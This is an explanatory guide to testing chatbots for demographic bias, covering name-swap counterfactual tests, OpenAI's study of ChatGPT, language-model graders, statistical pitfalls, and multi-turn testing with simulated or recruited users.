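A deployer needs a reliable way to measure a gap before finding out which component causes it. The usual method is the counterfactual test, in which the deployer sends the same request many times, changing only the identity cue, and compares the replies. Researchers tested employers this way before they tested chatbots. In a 2004 experiment that Eloundou and colleagues cite, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented applications for thousands of jobs. The callback rate was 50% higher for applicants with names like Emily or Greg than for those with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

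Chatbots are easier to test this way than employers, who would notice if the same application arrived twice. If a chatbot keeps no memory between conversations, researchers can send it the same message a thousand times under each name.

### The steps of a test

1. Collect requests that customers really send, and drop those whose correct answer depends on the customer's group.
2. Choose several identity cues for each group, and put them where the chatbot would normally receive them.
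3. Generate many replies to each request with each cue, in a new conversation every time.
4. Have a person or a grading model compare the replies without knowing which cue produced which.
5. Calculate the difference between the groups.
6. Repeat the test with cues that all come from one group, to see how large a difference chance produces.

Testers who invent requests tend to pick ones where they expect bias, so their results can't show how often customers would encounter it. A deployer with no customers yet may have to invent requests anyway. A language model can help write them, but someone needs to check its work. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) asked a model for pairs of prompts that differed only in the group they mentioned. The model at first wrote unpaired prompts and needed numbered steps and an example.

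Deciding which requests to drop also takes some judgement. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that assess how urgently emergency patients need care, excludes pregnancy and complaints such as prostate problems from its gender swaps because the swapped cases would make no medical sense.

A cue meant to change one trait can easily change others. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), which tests a model that grades call-centre staff, gives "Michael" and "Priya" as an example of a swap for gender. That swap also changes the person's apparent ethnicity, so either could explain a difference in the results. To test for religious bias, the researchers either changed only the name, for example from Daniel to Imran, or also added expressions such as "Inshallah" or "God bless". Changing only the name isolates its effect, while adding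 an expression is closer to how some customers write. A deployer could run both versions and compare them.

Results can depend on where the identity cue appears. Eloundou and colleagues gave ChatGPT the user's name either as a stored memory or in the profile that users can fill in. The same tasks produced the most stereotypes with both methods, but the rates were about twice as high with memory. One possible reason is that OpenAI told the model that the profile was irrelevant to nearly all requests. A deployer that keeps names in an account record should therefore test with names in that record, not in a message that begins "Hi, I'm Ashley".

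The last step, repeating the test within one group, is easy to skip, but it shows how large a gap chance alone can produce. Suppose a bank sends its chatbot 500 requests under women's names and 500 under men's, and 78% of the women's requests and 82% of the men's get complete answers. The bank then repeats the test with two sets of women's names. With samples of this size, differences of two or three points would be common, and about one repeat in twenty would show a difference of more than five, so the original four-point gap could easily be chance. With 5,000 requests per group, only one repeat in twenty would show a difference of more than about 1.6 points, and a four-point gap would be hard to dismiss as chance.

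Swapping names within a group also shows how much individual names matter. *EQUITRIAGE* includes swaps such as Keisha for Aaliyah, both names of Black women. If these swaps change the results as much as swapping a woman's name for a man's, gender probably doesn't explain the difference between the women's and men's results. The tester should mix the groups' requests in random order. If the provider updated its model after all the women's requests and before the men's, the effect of the update would look like bias.

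### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT

The study by Eloundou and colleagues was the first large test of this kind to use real conversations. The researchers started with English messages that paying ChatGPT users sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. GPT-4o sorted some 11.4 million of them into nine domains: art, business and marketing, education, employment, entertainment, health, law, technology and travel. The domains contained 66 tasks, such as debugging code, writing a cover letter and giving immigration advice. About 30% of the messages fitted one of the tasks. The researchers kept up to 20,000 messages per task and added a random sample of 100,000 from all the messages, including those that fitted no task.

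The study used only the first message of each conversation. If a different name changes ChatGPT's first reply, the user's later messages may no longer fit, because the user wrote them in response to the original reply.

For gender, the researchers used the 15 most common female and 15 most common male names among Americans born since 1960. At least 98% of the people with each name were of one gender. For race, they used 320 names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men or women. They drew two names at random from each group for every message, which gave four pairs of replies to compare. They tested GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o mini, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

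GPT-4o also graded the replies, which spared the company's staff from reading private conversations. The grading model received a request and two replies, but not the users' names. It chose among three options: giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. It was instructed to choose "neither" for minor differences. It graded every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, because a grading model may favour whichever reply comes first.

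The researchers then looked up which reply had gone to which name. For each request *x*, they calculated

*h*(*x*) = Pr(the pair fits a harmful stereotype) − Pr(the pair reverses it)

and averaged *h*(*x*) over all requests to get the harmful-stereotype score, *H*. The score is 1 if every pair fits a stereotype and 0 if names make no difference. It is negative if the chatbot goes against stereotypes more often than it follows them, which rarely happened.

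The request for "ece" (which can mean education or engineering) projects shows how the score works. When the user's name was Anthony, ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time and education 5%. When it was Ashley, Eloundou and colleagues found an almost even split, 48% to 52%. If we round Ashley's split to 50-50, she gets education and Anthony gets engineering in 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of pairs of responses. The reverse happens in 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%. The score for this request is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45.

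This equals the difference between Ashley's 50% and Anthony's 5%, and the same is true whenever there are only two kinds of reply. If *p*₍F₎ is the share of women who get education projects and *p*₍M₎ the share of men, then

*p*₍F₎(1 − *p*₍M₎) − (1 − *p*₍F₎)*p*₍M₎ = *p*₍F₎ − *p*₍M₎

The calculation holds only if the grader labels every such pair harmful. If the grader did so only 60% of the time, the score would fall to 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, even though ChatGPT's behaviour would be the same.

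Subtracting the reverse pairs removes stereotypes that arise by chance. Across the 66 tasks, reverse pairs were about a tenth as common as stereotyped ones. The two would have been equally common if names had made no difference, so this is strong evidence that the names affected ChatGPT's responses.

A low score doesn't mean a chatbot is good. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never responds has no name bias. A chatbot that is equally condescending to everyone would also score low.

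### What the test found, then and since

The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies by gender or race, on criteria including accuracy, completeness and clarity. That makes a large overall gap unlikely for those names. A gap confined to a rare kind of request could still have little effect on the average, and GPT-4o may have missed errors that a specialist would catch.

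Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in less than about 0.1% of pairs from ordinary traffic. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, though the model might, for example, recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. These rates cover only conversations in which ChatGPT knew the user's name, which were about 15% of conversations at the time.

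OpenAI also reported that when a name changed the answer, less than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The 0.1% figure covers all requests, including the many for which the name was irrelevant. Both figures leave out differences that the grading model rated as harmless, such as a shorter explanation.

Eloundou and colleagues compared four of the models with earlier versions that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and training rewards the ones that people prefer. On tasks chosen because they showed bias, stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common in the finished models. For example, when the prompt was only "44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa a reply about the ratio of adults to infants, and gave one named Anthony a reply about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model replied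 to both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Other changes made at the same stage may have contributed to the improvement.

All six models are now old, and later results do not show steady progress. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 lists scores of 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.00997 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on par with GPT-5.1 and not clearly different from the other two.

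These scores come from OpenAI's newer test of deliberately hard requests and have been divided by ten to approximate ordinary use. If they are proportions, GPT-5.5's score before the division was about 0.11, meaning that stereotyped pairs outnumbered reverse pairs by about 11 percentage points on the hard requests. The rate after the division would be 1.1%, still about ten times the 2024 average. But the requests are different and the factor of ten is only approximate, so the two tests can't show whether GPT-5.5 is more or less biased than the 2024 models.

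### Looking for differences nobody expected

A score for harmful stereotypes covers only what the grader is instructed to look for, so Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4o search for any recurring difference. They showed it seven requests at a time, each with a reply from "Model A" and one from "Model B". Both replies came from the same chatbot, but A's were to users with women's names and B's to users with men's names. GPT-4o generated short descriptions of how A and B differed and merged the duplicates. It then judged which reply in every pair fitted each description better.

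In ordinary traffic, replies to women used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference and ties count as half. Replies to men more often included specific examples (51.3%) and, in code, extra error handling (50.9%). In career advice, women got the friendlier reply in 53.5% of pairs, and men got more advice on long-term planning in 51.7%. Women seeking career advice would presumably want advice on long-term planning too.

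A search like this involves many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Under the usual 5% threshold, a test finds a difference one time in twenty when none exists. If a chatbot treats everyone equally and a tester checks 66 tasks separately, about three will appear to show bias, and the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95⁶⁶, or about 97%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 66 tasks, the tester would accept a difference only if it had less than a 0.05/66 = 0.076% probability of arising by chance. Eloundou and colleagues applied this correction to the differences that GPT-4o had suggested. In the run they report, no differences between replies to users with Black-sounding and white-sounding names remained significant after the correction.

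The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. A deployer that sends 50 requests for each of 66 tasks and finds no differences after correcting has learned very little. It could instead choose a few important comparisons in advance, or search for differences in half of its requests and check them on the other half.

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. In 100,000 pairs, chance alone would typically move the 50% figure by only about 0.16 percentage points. A result of 50.5% would therefore be about three times the typical error and very probably real, though hardly any user would notice it. A small test, however, can fail to detect a serious difference. If a bank's chatbot recommended a savings account to six of ten women and four of ten men, the difference would be consistent with chance, but a true gap of 20 percentage points would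 be serious. A report on a test should therefore give the size of the difference and its margin of error, as well as whether it is significant.

### Can a language model grade the replies?

The first version of OpenAI's grading instructions did not work because, when GPT-4o was shown which reply had gone to the woman and which to the man, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. When the researchers swapped the labels, it often called the same pair harmful again. The two verdicts could not both be right, so the researchers hid which group had received each reply.

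Even when the label is hidden, a reply can reveal the user's group, for instance by addressing the user as Ashley. The researchers filtered out such clues. A deployer that does the same should replace the clue and keep the reply, because deleting every reply that reveals the user's gender may remove some of the worst ones, such as career advice that starts "as a woman, you may prefer".

To check the grader, Eloundou and colleagues had people judge 50 pairs of replies for gender stereotypes and ran similar checks for race. They repeated the grading with models from other companies. The table shows how closely the scores from five of the graders matched the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

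| Grading model | Gender | Asian and white | Black and white | Hispanic and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (used in the study) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o and people agreed on the direction of the stereotype 90% of the time for gender, but only 42% of the time for Hispanic and white names. Many of the pairs with Hispanic and white names had scores close to zero, where the direction means little. Even so, the low rate of racial stereotypes that OpenAI reported is clearly less trustworthy than its result for gender.

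The researchers conclude that graders from other companies did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, but for Hispanic names the two large Llama models agreed with people much better than GPT-4o did. With so few pairs, the true correlation for GPT-4o could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.6, so chance may explain some of the difference. A deployer should still check its grader separately for each group it cares about.

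Even the correlation of 0.86 may overstate how closely the grader agrees with people. The researchers chose the 50 pairs to cover the whole range of scores, from strongly stereotyped to strongly reversed. People and models usually agree about extreme cases. In ordinary traffic, nearly all pairs are close to neutral, and agreement about those could be much weaker.

Different grader errors affect the score differently. If the grader flags stereotypes at random, the false alarms fall equally on stereotyped and reverse pairs, so the subtraction removes them. If it misses real stereotypes, the score is too low. If it labels a harmless pattern, such as more stories with female heroes for women, as harmful, the score is too high.

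The grader was less reliable on style. GPT-4o's judgements of which reply used simpler language correlated at only 0.48 with people's. In one case, a user asked ChatGPT to correct "I are to finish this". GPT-4o judged, with 100% confidence, that the reply explaining the verb error was simpler, while people slightly preferred the reply that only gave corrected sentences. The finding that women get simpler language in 52.1% of pairs may therefore overstate what a reader would notice. Eloundou and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept.

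OpenAI still used GPT-4o to grade GPT-5.5, about two years after GPT-4o's release. Keeping the same grader makes versions easier to compare, because a change in the score cannot come from the grader. But the original human ratings covered replies from much older models, and newer models may express stereotypes in ways that GPT-4o misses. A deployer could have people rate a few hundred recent pairs each year, including some that were graded as harmless, to find what the grader missed.

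Many deployers can run part of their test without deciding what counts as a stereotype. For example, software can check whether a shop's chatbot issued the refund, or count the suitable flats in each reply from a letting agency's chatbot.

### What a name does and does not change

A name can suggest a user's age and family wealth as well as gender and race. Lisa was most popular in the United States in the 1960s and Joshua about twenty years later, so a tester who compares the two also changes the user's likely age. If a chatbot gives Lakisha worse investment advice than Emily, it may be reacting to race, to assumed income or to both.

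A customer named Lakisha gets the worse advice whether the model is responding to her race or to an age or income it associates with her name, so the distinction may not matter much to her. It does matter to a company that wants to fix the problem, and perhaps to a court that has to decide whether race was the reason. To separate these causes, the tester can match names by age, use many names for each group, and state the customer's income in the request. If the gap disappears once income is stated, the model was probably inferring income from the name, and asking customers about their income would help.

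Common names with clear associations also make the test easier than real life. Some real customers have names like Taylor, which doesn't indicate gender, or names that rarely appear in the model's training data. Results for names like Ashley and Anthony are weak evidence of how the chatbot treats these customers.

*EQUITRIAGE* tests the effects of a name and a stated gender separately by changing one and keeping the other, so that "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". This shows which cue affects the model's output, but the unusual pairing of name and gender might also affect it.

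Names are a poor way to test for discrimination by disability and only partly work for religion. In a smaller experiment, Eloundou and colleagues used statements such as "I'm a Muslim. I live in Canada." and compared the replies with those given to a user who said only "I live in Canada." Across 12 tasks, harmful stereotypes about Hindus, Jews and Muslims were generally rare except in stories. Stating that the user was a woman had by far the largest effect. For users with impaired hearing or vision, career advice was among the tasks with noticeable stereotypes. Humans checked the grader's judgments on gender and race, so the results for religion and disability are less certain.

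The most serious objection to swapping names is that both groups send identical messages, so the test misses demand-side differences, which start with what users write. Amazon's shopping assistant could have passed a test with a thousand names and still failed customers who left out the word "is". A deployer can add versions of each request in different dialects, ideally written by people who speak them. The deployer then has to check that the versions mean the same thing, because they differ by more than a name.

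### When race and gender interact

A test of one trait at a time can miss a problem that affects only people with a certain combination of traits. Suppose a chatbot gives complete replies at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Black | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Average | 85% | 85% | 85% |

White women and Black men get incomplete replies twice as often as white men and Black women, but comparing users by gender alone or race alone shows no gap.

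Race and gender do interact in practice, though usually in less extreme ways. Eloundou and colleagues compared male and female names within each race and found that harmful gender stereotypes were most common for white-sounding names and least common for Asian-sounding ones. A company that tested for gender bias using only white-sounding names, as some researchers have done, could therefore overestimate the problem for its Asian customers.

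In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added traits to existing fairness tests. For example, they changed "female employee" to "older female employee" and left the rest of the question unchanged. They tested ten models on the resulting 479,066 items. GPT-5.2 checked the items, and experts reviewed a tenth of those it accepted and approved 93.5% of that sample.

For questions with a right answer, the researchers counted how often adding a trait turned a correct answer into a wrong one, which they call aggravation, and how often it did the opposite, which they call masking. The two can cancel out in the total score. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and adding "older" makes 45 of those answers wrong but corrects 45 of the 100 wrong ones. The model still scores 900, so a tester who looked only at the total would conclude that age made no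 difference. Each rate counts only the answers that could have changed in that direction, so the aggravation rate is 45/900 = 5% and the masking rate is 45/100 = 45%.

Zhang and colleagues found changes in both directions even when the average barely moved. The models' ranking also depended on which traits the questions mentioned, so a deployer that chose the fairest model on a gender test might have chosen a different one on a test of gender and age together. The questions include tasks such as spotting biased text or picking the least biased of several options, so the results do not directly measure how a chatbot treats its own users.

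Testing every combination of demographic traits soon becomes impractical. Two genders and four races make eight groups and 28 possible pairs of groups. Across 66 tasks, that is 1,848 comparisons, of which about 92 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. It is better for a deployer to test the combinations that matter most to its business. A lender, for example, might start with older Black women if they have complained about its service before.

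### Tiny averages and large salary gaps

OpenAI found harmful gender stereotypes in about one in a thousand pairs of replies. Born and colleagues found that models told men to ask for an average of $5,820 more than women. These results are compatible because OpenAI measured how often stereotypes appeared, while Born and colleagues measured the average difference in the amounts recommended.

OpenAI averaged over everything that people ask ChatGPT, and the user's name is irrelevant to most of those requests. The request for "ece" projects scored about 0.45, which means the replies to Ashley and Anthony differed by a very large amount. If one request in a thousand behaved like that and the rest showed no difference, the average would be 0.00045, or 0.045%. Born and colleagues asked only about job offers, where assumptions about gender can easily affect the reply.

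The two studies also counted different things. In the salary study, a randomly chosen man got a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman 54% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. If a grader called every pair with a lower figure for the woman a harmful stereotype, the score for this question would be between 0.08 (0.54 − 0.46) and 0.30 (0.65 − 0.35). If one request in a thousand were about salary, they would add at most 0.03 percentage points to the average for all traffic.

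If the chatbot recommended $128,000 to a woman and $131,000 to a man, with the same reasoning, a grader told to ignore minor differences would probably choose "neither". The gap would barely affect the score, even though every woman who followed the advice would ask for $3,000 less. Averaging the dollar figures for each gender reveals the gap immediately.

The studies also tested different models, which may explain some of the contrast. But a company that wants to use the same model for salary advice should not rely on an average of 0.1% for a general assistant. It should test salary questions and compare the suggested figures in dollars. A provider that publishes one average for all traffic could also publish the results for its worst tasks, so that deployers can see whether their use is among them.

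## Testing whole conversations

Most tests that swap a customer's name check only the chatbot's first reply, but many customers need several replies. Suppose two people ask an online shop about a missing parcel and both get a reasonable first answer. The chatbot then misreads one customer's second message. She explains again, it asks for an order number she has already given, and she closes the window. A test of first replies alone would not detect that she got worse service.

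A test that compares only first replies misses misunderstandings that the customer has to correct, and it misses customers who give up. It also misses cues that build up over several messages, such as a dialect in one, an address in another and a remark about church in a third. It can't show whether getting help depends on pushing back. If a chatbot refuses every refund at first but grants one to anyone who objects, the first replies are identical even though only the customers who object get their money.

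### How small differences add up

Suppose a chatbot misunderstands 5% of messages from one group of customers and 8% from another. In a conversation with six messages, the chance of at least one misunderstanding is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, for the first group and 1 − 0.92⁶, or about 39%, for the second. The gap between the groups grows from three percentage points per message to 13 per conversation.

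This calculation assumes that one misunderstanding makes the next neither more nor less likely. Real misunderstandings probably cluster, because people repeat the phrasings they are used to and because one wrong turn can confuse what follows. In the extreme case, the chatbot understands everything that most customers write and nothing that the rest write. Only 5% of one group's conversations and 8% of the other's would then contain a misunderstanding, but those customers would get no help. The average number of misunderstandings per conversation is 0.30 for one group and 0.48 for the other whether they are independent or clustered in this way, so a deployer can't tell from single replies how many customers had a bad conversation.

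The gap between groups also depends on how often misunderstandings are corrected. If 80% are corrected for customers in the first group and 60% for those in the second, the chance that at least one remains is about 6% for the first group and 18% for the second, again assuming independence. The second group is then three times as likely to be left with a misunderstanding, although it started with only 1.6 times as many.

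### Why the conversations stop matching

Testers can easily change only the identity cue until the chatbot first replies. If a customer named Emily gets a tracking link and one named Keisha gets a request for her order number, their next messages have to differ. By the fourth turn, Emily may be asking about a refund while Keisha is still looking for the number, so their fourth replies can't be meaningfully compared. Conversations with two customers of the same name can also diverge, because the chatbot's replies vary by chance.

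The tester has to compare the outcomes of whole conversations across two demographic groups. The tester gives both groups the same tasks, runs many conversations, and records whether the chatbot completed the task, how many turns it needed, whether it handed the customer over to staff, and whether the customer gave up. Replies within a conversation depend on one another, so 500 conversations of ten turns each do not count as 5,000 independent observations.

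Looking at one outcome alone can mislead. These are invented results for 1,000 conversations per group:

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot completed the task | 800 | 740 |
| Chatbot handed the customer to staff | 120 | 120 |
| Customer gave up | 50 | 110 |
| Conversation ended with the wrong result | 30 | 30 |
| Average turns in completed tasks | 6.1 | 6.2 |

The average number of turns looks equal across groups because it excludes customers who gave up, and in Group B those customers had the longest conversations.

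A software check and a customer's judgment can differ on whether a chatbot completed a task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people carried out 165 airline and retail tasks with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. Software checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A tester should record both the result of the check and the customer's own judgment, because a customer can get the right refund after a miserable conversation.

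The tester also has to supply the customer's side of the conversation, using a fixed script, a simulated user or a recruited person.

### Fixed scripts

With a fixed script, the tester writes all the customer's messages in advance and sends them regardless of how the chatbot replies. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer conversations, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) call this static evaluation. In interactive evaluation, each chatbot reply affects what the user writes next.

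Scripts are inexpensive and keep the two groups' messages identical apart from the cues being tested, so they suit tests of cues that build up over several messages. The tester can put hints about the customer's religion in the first four messages of one version and neutral remarks in the other, then end both with the same request. But a scripted customer cannot clear up a misunderstanding or give up, and the script may have the customer thank the chatbot for a refund after the chatbot has refused it.

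*FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for fairness over several turns, used 10,195 scripted five-turn dialogues to try to get models to make biased statements. In some, the scripted user named a group early on and later asked whether "they" were more likely to be terrorists. In others, the user kept insisting that a biased request was unbiased. GPT-4 judged whether the final reply was biased. In the dialogues about stereotypes, the average rate of biased replies ranged from 11.4% for Google's Gemma 7B to 22.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Five of the six models gave biased replies more often at the end of a dialogue than when they received only its last message.

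Those models are now of historical interest, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether a chatbot serves some groups worse than others. Its scripts don't vary the user's identity, and few customers would spend five messages trying to get a shop's chatbot to insult Muslims. A model could resist every provocation and still misunderstand African American English, or serve all groups of ordinary customers equally well despite giving in every time.

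In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) replaced the scripts with a language model that wrote each follow-up in response to the previous reply, and told it not to state negative stereotypes outright. The new conversations averaged 4.6 to 5.0 out of 5 for coherence, depending on the model tested, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 for the scripted ones. They also drew out less bias, with Llama 3.1 8B giving at least one biased reply in 18.8% of the new conversations and 48.9% of the scripted ones, though the two tests differ in other ways too.

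When Hida and colleagues extended the conversations from five turns to ten, another 8% to 11% of them, depending on the model, produced their first biased reply. But the share of biased replies at each turn did not rise consistently, so the increase came from the models having more chances to go wrong, as in the arithmetic above, rather than getting steadily worse. Fan and colleagues had concluded that bias accumulates over a conversation, but the biased question came last in some of their scripts, which would produce the same pattern.

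### Simulated customers with different habits

A simulated user can respond to whatever the chatbot writes. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test 20 models on 806 tasks in six fields, including customer service, health and travel. Each simulated user followed a private description of how that person seeks help. In every field except mathematics, all the users with a given task started from the same question and the same first reply, and their conversations diverged from there. This stops a lucky first reply from favouring one user. The step is unsuitable for a deployer testing for reactions to a name, because the name may already affect the first reply.

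On the same 132 customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.7% of conversations with self-doubting customers and 72.0% of those with customers who asked for reasons. Requests for reasons sometimes led models to transfer a case to staff unnecessarily, and some customers left before the chatbot had finished. In one case, 17 of the 20 models correctly restored a customer's service but then transferred the customer to a manager, when the policy was to close the case. A tester who counts transfers therefore also has to check which ones the policy called for.

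A chatbot could complete the task without giving customers the help they wanted. Across the 20 models, self-doubting customers had the highest average task score, 78.7 out of 100, but the lowest score for having their expressed needs met, 37.1. They wanted the chatbot to check a fact they were unsure of against their records, and it could often finish the task without doing so.

These personas show how a gap between demographic groups could arise even if the chatbot doesn't react to identity, though the personas are not demographic groups themselves and each combines several traits. Suppose 60% of customers in one group and 40% in another ask for reasons, and the rest of both groups are self-doubting. At Astra's success rates, the first group would succeed 81% of the time and the second 86%. Nobody has measured how common these habits are among real customers, so the size of any gap is unknown.

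*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) varies race, age and gender in conversations where two copies of the same model discuss benchmark questions. It studies how firmly a model holds its position and how receptive it is to the other speaker's, not customer outcomes such as whether someone gets a refund.

### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou and colleagues ran the same 165 tasks with 31 simulated users. The chatbot succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People wrote short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. Simulated users tended to provide all the relevant details at once and rarely expressed annoyance. More capable models were not reliably more realistic as users. In a small trial, instructions based on these findings made GPT-5-mini more like people in some respects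 but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulated customers who are articulate and patient are a serious problem for a fairness test. Groups of customers are likely to fare differently when requests are incomplete or misunderstandings go unrepaired. These simulated customers remove both situations for every group, so the test can miss those differences.

Giving a simulated user an identity can make it less realistic. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones on the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to act as a human user and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. In all three models tested with and without a persona, the persona also made what the simulated users disclosed about themselves less realistic.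 A model told to play a Muslim customer may therefore bring up personal details far more than real customers do, giving the chatbot much stronger cues than it would receive in use.

Simulated participants may also portray a group inaccurately. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to validate simulated participants, lists a study that compared 3,200 people across 16 identities with models told to adopt those identities. According to that study's title, such models can "harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups".

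Pushback is also hard to imitate. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user had stated. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its objections to challenges depended more than real users' did on whether the chatbot was right, as judged by another model. It objected to 21.1% of correct challenges and 48.8% of incorrect ones, compared with 19.3% and 23.8% for real users.

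A simulated customer like this could hide a harmful error. If a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she has no right to a refund, Luna may dispute the claim as false, while a real customer who doesn't know the rules may accept it. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 simulated users, they adjusted to challenges and endorsements much as people did, but pushed back about twice as often after a challenge. Huang recommends measuring these reactions separately for each simulator.

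### Drifting back into the assistant's role

One likely reason for these differences is that companies train language models to be helpful assistants, and a model playing a customer keeps some of that training. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model. They had the model reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant, and calculated the average difference:

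*v* = average of [*h*(as user) − *h*(as assistant)]

Here *h* is the list of activations at the start of each reflection. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its topic largely cancels out, and *v* should represent the difference between the two roles.

The researchers then measured how strongly the model's activations pointed along *v* while it played the user in 100 longer conversations. This signal weakened as the conversations went on. When the model had a demographic profile to follow, the signal was slightly stronger on average but fell faster. Long tests with simulated members of different groups may therefore be least realistic in their later turns, where differences in service have had the most time to build up.

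Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations made the model write more like a user, but it also exaggerated users' behavior. Real students in a tutoring test expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages and made mistakes in 9.7%. With the strongest adjustment, the simulated student expressed doubt in 57.2% and made mistakes in 24.7%. Strong adjustment also made the individual profiles that the model was supposed to follow less distinct, which would undermine a test that compares groups.

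Simulated users may be least realistic in when they give up. Jeong and colleagues took 735 real conversations that users had abandoned after eight turns and asked models to predict, turn by turn, when the user would leave. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right turn in 10.7% of conversations and GPT 5.4 in 3.9%, compared with 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight turns at random.

### Recruiting people

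Participants from the groups concerned bring their own wording, patience and knowledge to the conversations. The tester should assign the same tasks at random within each group and describe them in plain terms, so participants don't copy the wording of the instructions. Keeping real names out of some conversations also helps separate the effect of a customer's name from the effect of their wording.

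The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Suppose a chatbot completes 85% of tasks for one group and 75% for another. A tester needs about 250 conversations per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the second group's rate is 80% instead, the tester needs about 900 per group. With four tasks per person, that is 225 people in each group, and somewhat more because one person's conversations tend to be similar. In the retail study by Seshadri and colleagues, four tasks took 35 to 40 minutes, so a test of this size would take around 280 hours of participants' time.

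Recruited people are also imperfect substitutes for customers. They have none of their own money at stake, and they may continue a hopeless conversation because they are being paid to finish it, so a study that uses them will probably underestimate how many customers give up.

People can still reveal faults that simulated users don't. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 48.9% of failed conversations with simulated users to the chatbot alone, about twice the share with people, who caused more of the failures themselves. A deployer that relied on the simulated conversations might work on how the chatbot carries out orders when customers needed it to ask clearer questions.

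### When simulation is good enough

A simulated user can be unrealistic and still measure a gap correctly, provided it is wrong by the same amount for both groups. If the error is the simulated success rate minus the real one, then

simulated gap = real gap + (error for group A − error for group B)

Suppose real customers succeed 75% of the time in group A and 65% in group B, while simulated customers succeed 80% of the time in both. The simulation overestimates success by 5 points for group A and 15 points for group B, which hides the real 10-point gap. The retail study gives reason to expect unequal errors, since its simulated customers predicted white participants' results better than Black participants'.

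Simulation is good enough for finding faults that a developer can confirm by reading the conversation, such as a chatbot that asks for the same order number three times. It also helps developers check whether a new version of the model has broken something, and compare many designs before choosing a few to test properly. Using several simulators makes it less likely that a result reflects the quirks of one. The deployer should investigate any gap that simulated customers reveal, but finding no gap is weak evidence of equal service.

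A deployer needs to test its chatbot with people from the groups concerned before claiming that it serves them equally well, and also when the suspected problem involves dialect, users giving up or their reluctance to object. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the broad comparison with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every area and includes both easy and hard ones. For a fairness test, enough people from each group have to do these tasks, because a check on 200 customers that includes only ten Black participants would provide almost no information about the gap between Black customers and others.

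## Monitoring a chatbot in use

A deployer needs to keep checking its chatbot after launch, even if it has tested the chatbot with people from every group. The provider may update the model, the deployer will change its instructions, and customers will ask for things no tester thought of. The deployer can log every conversation, but to compare groups it must know which group each user belongs to, and most deployers do not record users' race, religion or nationality. According to the UK government's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023), organisations rarely collect such data to make AI fairer, except in recruitment.

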